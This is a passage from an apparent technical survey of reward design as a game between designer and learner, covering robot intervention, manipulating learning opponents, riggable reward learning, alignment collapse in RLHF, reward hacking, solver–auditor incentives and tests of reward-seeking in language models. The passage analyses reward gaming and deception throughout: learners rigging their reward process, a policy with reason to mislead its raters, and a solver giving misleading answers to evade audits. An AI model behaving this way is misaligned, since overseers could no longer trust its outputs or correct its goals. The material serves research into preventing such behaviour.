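Here ε is the progress expected per step, and the weight w, between 0 and 1, makes older steps count for less. Suppose ε is 0.02, w is 0.9 and the program looks back over five steps. The score is 0.7 × 0.082 = 0.057 if V has stayed at 0.3, and zero if V has risen by 0.02 a step. A low value alone does not trigger a takeover, because robots often pass through unpromising positions while gripping or aligning an object.

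Once the predicted score is high enough, the program looks up a similar past failure, finds a good state that the robot later reached in that episode, and steers towards it. Deng and colleagues tested this on five tasks with a real arm, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel:

| Method | Success | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 54% | – |
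| Human takeovers only (HiL-SERL) | 81% | 34.3% |
| With failure prediction | 77% | 24.6% |
| With the value-trend trigger | 88% | 14.6% |

Success rates come from 20 attempts on each of five tasks, so the lead over human takeovers alone is seven successes in 100 and could be due to chance. The drop in human control is much larger and occurred on all five tasks. However, the robot may not have needed less correction overall, because the measure excludes the steps that the program controlled. On two tasks, removing the value-trend component lowered success from 95% to 85% and raised human control from 11.1% to 16.9%.

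The trigger can be only as reliable as its value estimates, which Deng and colleagues train beforehand on recorded successes and failures. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the intervening program instead learns alongside the robot's policy. It decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control, with a human as backup.

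## When designer and learner adapt to each other

A designer that can neither directly reward nor interrupt the learner can still influence it if the learner's reward depends on both players' moves. By responding to what the learner does, the designer changes which behaviour earns the learner more reward. If the designer's rewards also depend on the learner's behaviour, the learner has the same kind of influence over the designer.

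### Influence without payments

Suppose the designer and the learner repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 3, so each gets 2 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. The designer plays tit-for-tat, and γ is 0.9.

It helps to measure payoffs as discounted averages, which are the discounted sums multiplied by 1 − γ. Let P be the share of rounds in which the learner cooperates, weighted in the same way. The designer's share is then 0.1 + 0.9P, because it cooperates in the first round and copies the learner afterwards. The payoffs are

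- learner: 3 × (0.1 + 0.9P) − P = 0.3 + 1.7P
- designer: 3P − (0.1 + 0.9P) = −0.1 + 2.1P

Whatever the learner does, the two payoffs lie on a straight line. The learner can earn more only by raising P, which also raises the designer's payoff.

Press and Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force such a relation, using what they called zero-determinant strategies. In 2025, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended the idea to games whose state changes. Suppose the designer wants

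α × designer's payoff + β × learner's payoff + κ = 0.

Let z be the same combination of the two players' rewards in a single round. The designer needs a function ψ of the state and its own move such that, in every state and for every pair of moves,

z = ψ(now) − γ × expected ψ(next) − (1 − γ) × expected ψ(first).

The designer controls ψ(next) by choosing its next move in response to what has just happened. If we multiply the equation for round t by γᵗ and add up all the rounds, the ψ(now) and ψ(next) terms cancel as in potential-based shaping, leaving ψ(first). The equations' last terms add up to −ψ(first), so the total is zero. The calculation doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so the relation holds even if the learner remembers the whole game.

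For tit-for-tat in this example, α = 1.7, β = −2.1 and κ = 0.8 work, with ψ = −8 for cooperating and 0 for defecting:

| Who cooperates | Designer's reward | Learner's reward | z | ψ(now) − 0.9ψ(next) − 0.1ψ(first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 | −8 + 7.2 + 0.8 |
| Designer only | −1 | 3 | −7.2 | −8 + 0 + 0.8 |
| Learner only | 3 | −1 | 8 | 0 + 7.2 + 0.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 + 0 + 0.8 |

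With discounting, no strategy can keep the two payoffs exactly equal in this game. A designer that opens by cooperating never recovers its first-round loss to a learner that always defects, and one that opens by defecting comes out ahead of a learner that always cooperates. As γ approaches 1, the first round matters less and tit-for-tat comes close to equalizing the payoffs.

### Learning such a strategy

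Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that a designer that learns from its own reward may abandon tit-for-tat. McAvoy and colleagues avoid this problem by training the designer on the condition itself, with an objective that does not include long-run payoffs. One neural network represents the designer's policy and another represents ψ. After each round, the program adjusts both networks to bring the two sides of the equation closer together.

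In tests with γ = 0.99, the designer trained against 100 opponents in turn, each with a random fixed policy. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, a designer aiming for equal payoffs learned a strategy very similar to tit-for-tat. The designer also succeeded in a two-state game where the advantage switched players every round.

A third game had two levels of cooperation. Mild cooperation lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 3, while full cooperation lowered it by 2.5 and raised the other's by 4, so the players together did best if both cooperated mildly. The designer's strategy made mutual mild cooperation the best outcome for a selfish learner. The same happened when the designer aimed for a relation that no strategy can enforce in that game, so an approximate solution can be enough.

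The designer's strategy also affects whether and how the learner comes to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that gradually improves its own payoff soon cooperates, and both players' payoffs rise throughout. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the designer repeats a move that did well and changes one that did badly. This also leads the learner to cooperate, but more slowly, and the designer's payoff may fall along the way. Against most other strategies, the learner ends up always defecting.

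McAvoy and colleagues also let both players learn at once, in a prisoner's dilemma with unrewarded rounds between the rewarded ones. Average payoffs rose over 100 runs, but some runs stalled. In a stalled run they examined, the designer's strategy already made cooperation worthwhile, but the learner's policy-gradient method had failed to find the best response.

These games all have two players and few states. The designer also has to see the learner's moves and know both players' rewards. Once the designer has found its strategy, it must keep that strategy fixed, and only the learner can improve further.

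### Exploiting a learner's update rule

Tit-for-tat works without any knowledge of how the learner learns. A designer with that knowledge can exploit it. Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a learner that follows upper confidence bounds (UCB). At step t it chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(ln t / number of times tried).

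The second term is a bonus for actions the learner has seldom tried. In a fixed environment, this rule finds the best action while wasting few steps on the others. But the designer can change the rewards after the learner has formed its averages. In the main example, the learner chooses between A and B:

| Designer's move | Learner's reward for A | Learner's reward for B | Designer's reward if A | Designer's reward if B |
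|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

The designer first plays the bait to raise the learner's average for A, then switches to the trap. B is now better for the learner, but A's average still includes the earlier rewards.

With c = 0.2 and 1,000 rounds of bait, the learner kept choosing A for another 3,526 rounds. By then its average for A had fallen to 0.5716, and the bonus of 0.0086 brought A's total to 0.5802. The learner had tried B only once, for a reward of 0, but B's bonus had grown to 0.5803, just enough to make the learner try B again.

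Kocabay and colleagues prove that the designer earns more than in a Stackelberg equilibrium if

trapped rounds × (trap payoff − Stackelberg value) > preparation rounds × (Stackelberg value − worst payoff in preparation).

The proof assumes that when the learner escapes, the designer returns to its Stackelberg policy and the learner best-responds from then on, but a UCB learner may not best-respond.

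The example does not satisfy this inequality. The designer's best commitment is to play the trap with probability 10/11. This makes A and B equally good for the learner and gives the designer 0.909 a round if the learner chooses A. The left side is then 3,526 × 0.091 = 321, and the right side is 1,002 × 0.909 = 911.

Over 200,000 rounds, a designer that used the trap and then returned to the 10/11 mix earned 150,188, compared with 95,009 for one that used the mix throughout. The second figure is low because the indifferent learner chose A only about half the time. If it had always broken ties in the designer's favour, the designer would have earned 181,818. Playing the trap 90% of the time would make A better for the learner by 0.01 and earn the designer about 177,000 without deception. Deception therefore earned more than a poorly chosen commitment here, but less than the designer would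 have earned by giving the learner this small incentive to choose A.

The theorem can still apply to learners that explore less. With c = 0.1 in the same game, B's bonus stays below 0.45 for about 600 million rounds, so a single baited trial of each action would keep the learner on A for all 200,000 rounds and earn the designer almost 1 per round.

In random games with ten actions per player, the learner escaped after two rounds, and the designer earned 2,107 through deception, compared with 9,897 for the simulated Stackelberg policy. In the main example, a learner that reset its averages after a sudden drop in reward escaped the trap after three rounds, which eliminated the designer's advantage.

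### Users who mislead their own agents

A designer can also influence other players through the reward it gives its own learner. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) considers people who enter their preferences into software that then plays for them, such as an advertiser's bidding program. Each program learns to do well according to the preferences entered, but the user's payoff depends on their true preferences. The users are therefore in a game with each other, in which each chooses what preferences to enter.

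In one example, two firms each have a production cost of 1/2 per unit, and the market price is 1 minus the total quantity. Each firm tells its program a cost, and the programs learn the equilibrium quantities for the declared costs:

| Declared costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.0278 and 0.0278 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 0.25 and 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.0313 and 0.0156 |
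| 2/5 and 2/5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 and 0.02 |

The first firm declares a cost of 3/8, which makes its program produce more than its true cost justifies. The second firm's program responds by producing less, and the first firm gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. The resulting quantities are those of a Stackelberg equilibrium with the first firm as leader, so the false declaration works as a commitment.

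The second firm has the same incentive. When each firm responds optimally to the other's declaration, both declare 2/5 and earn less than if they had told the truth. Buyers benefit from the lower price.

In other games, mutual misreporting can leave both users better off, as in Kolumbus and Nisan's example of a game with a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other player does). In games similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by being the only one to misreport, but if both misreport optimally, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users of learning programs have a reason to misreport in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is normally a dominant strategy, but not in first-price auctions.

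These results describe average payoffs over very long play, in games where the programs' average behaviour is known to approach an equilibrium. They also give a designer a second reason to choose a reward that differs from its own objective. In the work of Singh and colleagues, such a reward made up for the learner's limitations. Here the reward also affects how the other player's learner behaves, which matters even if the designer's own learner has no such limitations.

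### Rewards that the learner can influence

If the designer works out what to reward while the learner is acting, the learner may be able to influence the result. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe reward learning as a process that turns the full history of actions and observations into probabilities for different reward functions. They define two desirable properties:

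- The process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the learner follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
- The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the learner can only discover it.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's goal is easier and worth 10, and the doctor's is worth 1.

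| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer, either one equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | None on average, but it decides the goal if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | It decides the goal | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child asks its mother even if there is a penalty of 1 for asking her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father is better by 1 under either goal alone. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the process is unriggable, an optimal learner never accepts a certain loss under every possible reward function.

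Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program normally earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. But the program expects more reward if it swaps them, since losing on purpose is easier than winning.

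In their counterfactual remedy, the designer fixes a default policy in advance and defines the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced if the learner had followed that policy. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever she would say. Asking the father can provide evidence about her answer but cannot change the goal.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with Q-learners on a small grid. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. Until a learner asked someone, the ordinary process gave each goal a probability of 1/2. The default policy was to ask the mother, so the rewards here count her answer as correct:

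| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In each of the first two rows, the answer is always the same, so a learner can know it without asking. In the first case, the ordinary learner still makes a pointless trip to ask, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer. In the second case, it avoids asking because it calculates that taking the money without asking is worth 4.9, while hearing "doctor" would leave it with a goal worth at most 1.

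The counterfactual learner must be able to work out what would have happened under the default policy. The designer must also settle the learning process in advance, including what counts as "asking" and what counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while the learner is running will almost certainly be riggable, so this remedy leaves little room for later corrections. Hudson's corrigible goals allow later corrections and are meant to remove the learner's reason to resist them.

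### Alignment collapse

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to get high scores from the reward model. They often repeat the cycle, refitting the reward model to the policy's new answers, so the policy's answers influence its own future reward.

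Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training goes wrong because it ignores this influence. For example, suppose that answers differ only in length, y, and that their true quality is 4y − y², which is highest at y = 2. The reward model gives a score of φ + y. Refitting can change only φ, and sets it so that the score equals the true quality at the current length. The policy maximises the score minus y²/8, a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers.

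With φ fixed, the slope of the policy's objective is 1 − y/4, so the answers get longer until y = 4, where their quality is zero. Refitting lowers φ as quality falls, but this lowers every score equally, so it creates no incentive for shorter answers.

A policy that foresaw the refitting would take into account that φ = 3y − y², which has slope 3 − 2y. The full slope is then

(1 − y/4) + (3 − 2y) = 4 − 2.25y,

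which is zero at y = 1.78, where quality is 3.95 out of a possible 4. In general, the full gradient is

gradient with the reward model fixed + (effect of φ on the objective) × (effect of the policy on the refitted φ).

Ordinary training omits the second part, which Gauthier and colleagues call the parameter-steering term. Like the hypergradient for a designer, it counts the other player's response. They show that including it is equivalent to training on an effective reward for each answer, namely its score plus the effect that more training data like it would have on the average score. In the example, an overrated answer lowers φ in proportion to how overrated it is. The effective reward is therefore

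score − (score − true quality) = true quality.

They call it alignment collapse when, without this term, the policy keeps exploiting errors in the reward model and refitting the model does not correct the policy.

Armstrong and colleagues treat an incentive to influence the reward model as a danger, but it helps in the length example because the policy can influence only which answers enter the training data. Every answer still receives a correct rating, so the average score cannot exceed the average true quality. The child, by contrast, can choose which parent's answer determines its goal, and nothing corrects that choice. If a policy with foresight could mislead the people who rate its answers, it would have a reason to do so, because their mistakes would raise its later scores.

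### The correction and its tests

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model. They replace that matrix with the identity and count only an answer's effect on its own score, which gives

score − k × (score − true quality) × (length of the score's gradient)².

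k sets the strength of the correction, and the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters. Since true quality is unknown in practice, a second version, lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the earlier score was probably too high.

In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, ordinary training moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while FPO with access to true quality reached it. Two simpler changes also helped. Ordinary training mostly avoided collapse with a larger reward model, and it came close to the best action when the reward model kept training on all past data, though keeping only the last 500 samples did not reliably help.

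The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit. In the simulation, this assumption failed at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed with the full matrix.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the original model took the place of human raters. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

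| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| FPO with lookahead against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 |

The comparison in the first row gives FPO an advantage, because FPO consulted the rater about all eight answers before choosing one, while ordinary RLHF used only the reward model's scores. Lookahead, which did not consult the rater this way, won 54.6% of the comparisons that were not ties. That lead is modest and comes from a single training run of each method.

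The choice of rater also makes the result harder to interpret. The rater scored each answer by the probability the original model assigned to its words, so the "true preference" was for answers the original model was likely to generate. Some of FPO's advantage on TruthfulQA may come from staying closer to that model.

### Who leads in preference training

Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, while PARL and several other bilevel methods do the reverse.

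The two orders lead to different solutions in the length example. If the policy leads, the score still rises by 1 per unit of length, but the policy limits length because its optimisation takes the refitting into account. If the reward model leads, the designer can change that slope. With a slope of 0.5, a fully trained policy stops where 0.5 = y/4, at the ideal length of 2. The designer chooses this slope for the behaviour it produces, so it need not be the best fit to anyone's ratings.

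Which side can lead depends on how fast each side adapts. If developers refit the reward model almost completely after every small policy update, the reward model stays close to a best response to the current policy, so the policy can lead. If they train the policy almost completely after each small change to the reward model, the policy stays close to a best response, so the reward model can lead. In both cases, the slower side leads only if its updates take the faster side's response into account. Ordinary RLHF leaves that response out of the policy's updates, so the policy does not lead even when the timing would allow it.

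Developers can also alternate between the two sides, training each almost completely before switching to the other. Each side then best-responds to the other's latest version, and neither leads. In the length example, this settles at y = 4, the same bad outcome as ordinary training. The Llama experiment fits neither order exactly, since the policy and the reward model each took one small step every four prompts. Keeping old data also weakens the case for treating the policy as the leader, because the reward model then responds to all the policies that produced the data, which leaves the current policy with less influence.

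## Reward design for language models as a game

If the reward model is the leader in preference training, the designer has to predict how the language model will respond to each possible reward.

### The regularised best response

The learner reads a prompt x and writes a response y. In preference training it usually maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the base model, meaning the model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over the learner's own responses. It is zero if the learner writes exactly as the base model does, and it grows as the learner favours responses that the base model rarely gives. The penalty helps keep the learner's writing fluent, and β sets its weight.

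The problem has a unique solution,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising one response's reward by d multiplies its odds against any other response by exp(d/β), so only differences in reward matter. If the base model gave every response the same probability, this would be the softmax policy from entropy regularisation. Garrido-Merchán pairs such policies with quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes.

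The base model's probabilities remain in the solution, and so do its biases. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a political question that the base model answers with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the designer can do better than pass these values on:

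| Reward for the left-leaning and neutral responses | Chance of the neutral response | User's expected utility | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the true utilities) | 23% | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| 0 and 3 | 69% | 1.69 | 1.00 |

The designer does better with the exaggerated reward only because its objective does not penalize departure from the base model. If it did, at the same rate β, its objective would be the same as that of a learner with the true utilities, and passing those utilities on would be optimal. The true utilities would then score 1.23 − 0.07 = 1.16 and the exaggerated ones 0.69. In Wang and colleagues' game, only the learner's objective includes the penalty, and the designer limits departures by keeping every reward between 0 and a bound B.

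### Why the best bounded reward is a threshold

Suppose the user's utility for response y is u(y), and U is the expected utility under the learner's current policy. If the designer raises the reward for y, the learner gives y more often and every other response proportionally less often. This helps the user exactly when y is better than average:

slope of U in r(y) = π(y) × (u(y) − U)/β.

This is the hypergradient for a one-step problem. Its sign depends only on whether the response is better or worse than average, so the designer should raise the reward for every better response to B and lower the reward for every worse one to 0. Wang and colleagues prove that the best bounded reward has this form. The threshold between better and worse responses equals the expected utility that the learner delivers under that same reward.

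With only two responses, exaggerating the reward has the same effect as lowering β. With more responses, the form of the reward matters too. Suppose the base model gives three responses with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the user values them at 0, 1 and 1.5. With β = 1 and B = 2, the designer could choose among these rewards:

| Reward | Values | Chance of each response | Expected utility |
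|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.44, 0.42, 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Utilities stretched to the bound | 0, 1.33, 2 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Only the best response | 0, 0, 2 | 0.53, 0.19, 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Threshold | 0, 2, 2 | 0.24, 0.63, 0.13 | 0.82 |

Rewarding only the best response does worst because the base model hardly ever gives it. The threshold reward does best by favouring a good response that the base model already gives fairly often. But it makes the best response slightly less likely than the true utilities do, because the learner has no incentive to choose the best response over the second best.

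To find the threshold, the designer weights each response by its base probability, multiplies the weights of responses at or above a trial threshold m by exp(B/β), and adds up

weight × (u(y) − m).

The sum falls steadily as m rises and is zero only at the best threshold, so the designer can find that threshold by bisection, halving the search range each time. In the example, the search range is 0 to 1.5 and the first trial is 0.75. The sum is positive there, so the threshold must be higher. The next trials, 1.125 and 0.9375, are both too high, and the search converges to 0.82.

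A language model has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues estimate the sum from ten samples. They also replace the sharp step with an S-shaped curve, B/(1 + exp(−α(u − m))), where α sets the steepness, because with a sharp step a tiny error in the estimated utility could move a response's reward from 0 to B. When α is zero, the curve has no effect on the learner, and as α grows, the curve approaches the optimal step. For some value of α, it does at least as well as using the true utilities as rewards, provided that those utilities also lie within the bound.

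### Tests on text generation

Wang and colleagues tested the method without training the language model at all. The reward instead steered the choice of each next word or word fragment, called a token. ARGS, one of the two steering methods, takes the ten likeliest next tokens and adds a reward model's score for the text so far to each token's log-probability. Controlled decoding (CD) uses a trained estimate of the finished response's reward. A public reward model stood in for the user's utility, and GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts in each setting:

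| Model, prompts and steering method | Reward, no steering | Reward, unshaped | Reward, threshold | Threshold wins or ties against unshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
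| Llama3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The threshold reward had an average win-tie rate of 66.8% against the unshaped reward, and 69.6% and 66.7% against two simpler ways of rescaling it. These rates count ties as successes, so they don't show that the threshold reward won two comparisons in three. Two equally good methods would also reach 66% if about a third of the comparisons ended in ties. The reward scores are more informative, especially those from three tests in which one reward model steered the text and a different one scored it. The threshold reward scored higher than the unshaped one in all three, though in one test the difference was small (−4.52 against −4.58).

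The theory applies only loosely to these results because every method always picked the highest-scoring token, whereas the learner in the theorem randomises. CD brought no real improvement with Llama3-8B even before shaping, so Wang and colleagues left it out of the main results for that model.

### What the bound does about reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a higher score from the reward model while the responses get worse. Wang and colleagues produced it with ARGS on Qwen3-8B by raising the strength of the reward, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2. Without shaping, the average score rose, but the responses' win-tie rate against the base model fell below 40%. Capping the reward at 5 or 2 per token lowered the score and improved win-tie rates at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, hacking did not appear at any strength.

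A bound helps because it limits how far the learner can move. When the reward applies to whole responses, the odds between any two can change by at most a factor of exp(B/β), and the KL divergence from the base model is at most B/β. When the reward acts at every token, that KL limit is multiplied by the number of tokens. With B = 10 and β = 1, the limit is 10 per token, enough for the learner to always pick a token that the base model would pick once in 22,000 tries. This limit is very loose for long responses, so the main evidence for the bound is the experiment.

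Capping alone does not make a good reward. In the SHP setting with Qwen3-8B, cutting off the reward at the bound scored 3.29 with ARGS, barely above the 3.26 of the unshaped reward, and 2.96 with CD, below the unshaped 3.10. Setting the threshold at the average utility of the sampled responses scored 3.30 with ARGS and 3.18 with CD, while the computed threshold scored 3.40 and 3.37.

The theorem also assumes that the user's utility is known. If a reward model overrates a kind of response, the threshold reward may amplify the mistake. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to the scores made almost no difference, but the learner can exploit a consistent error because it doesn't average out as random noise does.

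### A solver and an auditor

In the threshold game, one learner faces a fixed reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a designer that sets rewards for two learners, a solver and an auditor. The solver gives an honest answer or a misleading one, such as a confident guess, and the auditor decides whether to check it. Let p be the probability that the answer is honest and q the probability that the auditor checks it.

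The solver gains G from misleading, which represents habits left over from earlier training, and loses a penalty D if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns C for catching a misleading answer, loses F for auditing an honest one, and pays A for every audit. Then

- the solver's gain from being honest is q × D − G
- the auditor's gain from auditing is (1 − p) × C − p × F − A.

If the solver were always honest, the auditor would stop auditing. The solver would then start to mislead, the auditor would resume its audits, and the solver would become honest again. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with both gains equal to zero:

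q = G/D and p = (C − A)/(C + F),

provided that G is positive and smaller than D, and C is larger than A.

The penalty for misleading answers affects only how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's rewards affect only how often the solver is honest. Suppose G = 0.5, D = 2, C = 1, F = 1 and A = 0.2. The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and 40% of answers are honest. If the designer doubles the penalty to 4, the auditor needs to check only 12.5% of answers to keep the solver indifferent. The honest share stays at 40%, and uncaught misleading answers rise from 45% to 52.5% of all answers. To get more honest answers, the designer has to change the auditor's rewards, for example by raising C to 3, which raises the honest share to 70%.

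Economists call this result the paradox of penalties in inspection games. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but people also responded to the penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

The paradox disappears if the designer can commit to a rate of checking. Suppose a reliable judge reviews a random 10% of answers, whatever the auditor does. The solver is then honest if 0.1 × D exceeds G, so a penalty above 5 is enough. Agarwal and colleagues propose random review of answers that the auditor has not flagged, for tasks where no test can determine the right answer. Their experiments use programming tasks, which have such tests, and do not include random review.

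### Searching over reward profiles

In theory, a designer can use fixed rewards to bring the equilibrium arbitrarily close to one where every answer is honest and none are audited. With C = 100 and D = 100, 98.8% of answers are honest and the auditor checks 0.5% of answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue for changing the rewards over time because the equilibrium is not stable. Learners that improve gradually may not converge to it, and a designer that adjusts the rewards as they adapt might keep them at a better outcome.

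The designer cannot calculate how two language models will respond to a set of rewards, so it has to try them out. Agarwal and colleagues use a bandit algorithm, which chooses repeatedly among options and learns the value of each only by trying it. The options are eight reward profiles: a default and seven variations, such as more reward for abstaining or a heavier penalty for missed bugs. Each of 80 rounds has four steps:

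1. The algorithm picks a profile.
2. The solver trains for 75 steps while the auditor stays fixed, and then the auditor trains for 75 steps while the solver stays fixed.
3. The designer estimates its own value from fresh tasks.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate for that profile.

The designer's value is 1 for a correct answer that the auditor does not flag, −0.3 for a correct answer that it flags, 0.5 for a wrong answer that it flags, −1 for a wrong answer that it does not flag, and 0.1 if the solver abstains.

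The algorithm picks a profile by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each profile from a normal distribution centered on that profile's average value so far, then picks the profile with the highest score. The distribution is wider for profiles with little recent data. This method usually concentrates on the best profiles but keeps trying uncertain ones. Results lose 10% of their weight each round because a profile's value changes as the learners change.

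In the main run, this search barely distinguished between the profiles. The algorithm picked each one between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The random draws typically varied by about 0.4, more than 20 times that range, so the choices were close to random. If the changing rewards helped, it was probably because of their variety or their average, not because the algorithm identified a good profile.

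### Fewer wrong answers, and more abstentions

In the experiment, both learners started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor saw the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. Agarwal and colleagues count every wrong program as a hallucination and give the rate as a share of all samples, including abstentions. They tested the solver on 200 held-out tasks, with eight attempts each, and on 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems:

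| Training | Hallucinations, held-out tasks | Hallucinations, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |
| Solver and auditor, default profile throughout | 59.8% | – |
| Solver and auditor, rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Solver alone, no reward for abstaining | 62.2% | – |
| Solver alone, 0.1 for abstaining | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's headline reductions come from this table. On the held-out tasks, the rate of 28.6% is 52% lower than the 59.8% of the default profile, the best of the three main baselines. On LiveCodeBench, the rate of 56.8% is 32% lower than the 84.0% with rewards of 0 or 1.

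These baselines gave the solver little reason to abstain. In the baseline with rewards of 0 or 1 and the one with the solver alone, a wrong answer and an abstention both earned nothing, so guessing could only help. In the default profile, an abstention and a wrong answer that the auditor missed both earned 0.1. Several of the changing profiles rewarded abstaining clearly more than an unnoticed mistake. A fairer test would compare the changing rewards with a fixed profile that also rewards abstaining more.

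The run with the default profile illustrates the problem in the theory. As the solver improved, the auditor lost its incentive to look for bugs, and by round 46 it abstained 99.7% of the time. In that profile, abstaining never earned it a negative reward, while a false alarm or an invalid test did.

Under changing rewards, the solver tended to abstain on tasks it was more likely to fail. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer the held-out tasks on which it would have abstained, 86% of its programs failed, compared with 58% over all tasks. On LiveCodeBench the figures were 99% and 85%.

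Even so, by the designer's measure of value, this solver did worse on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model. Agarwal and colleagues blame a balance between answering and abstaining that no longer suited the harder tasks. The measure may also contribute, because it can rate a wrong answer above an abstention. A wrong answer that the auditor catches with probability c is worth 1.5c − 1 to the designer and an abstention is worth 0.1, so the designer prefers the wrong answer when c is above 0.73.

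The last row of the table gives a reason to doubt the assumption that learners best-respond. The rewards were 1 for a correct program and 0.1 for abstaining, so a solver that succeeds 42% of the time, as the forced solver did, should answer far more often than it abstains. But the solver trained alone on those rewards abstained on 97.5% of the held-out tasks. One likely cause is the training method, GRPO, which compares eight responses to the same task and rescales their rewards. If seven of the eight are wrong programs, rescaling gives the remaining response the same weight whether it is an abstention with a reward of 0.1 or a correct program with a reward of 1.

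Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences may partly reflect chance. The runs also had no KL penalty, so the closed-form response does not describe these learners.

### Whether trained models pursue the reward

Reward-design models assume that the learner pursues the reward it gets. A trained language model might instead have learned to do what its developers intend, and it would behave like a reward-seeking model as long as the reward matches that intention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training.

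They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards one way of writing code, such as a compact list expression, and users who prefer the alternative, an explicit loop. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

rate of compact expressions when the grader prefers them − rate when the users do.

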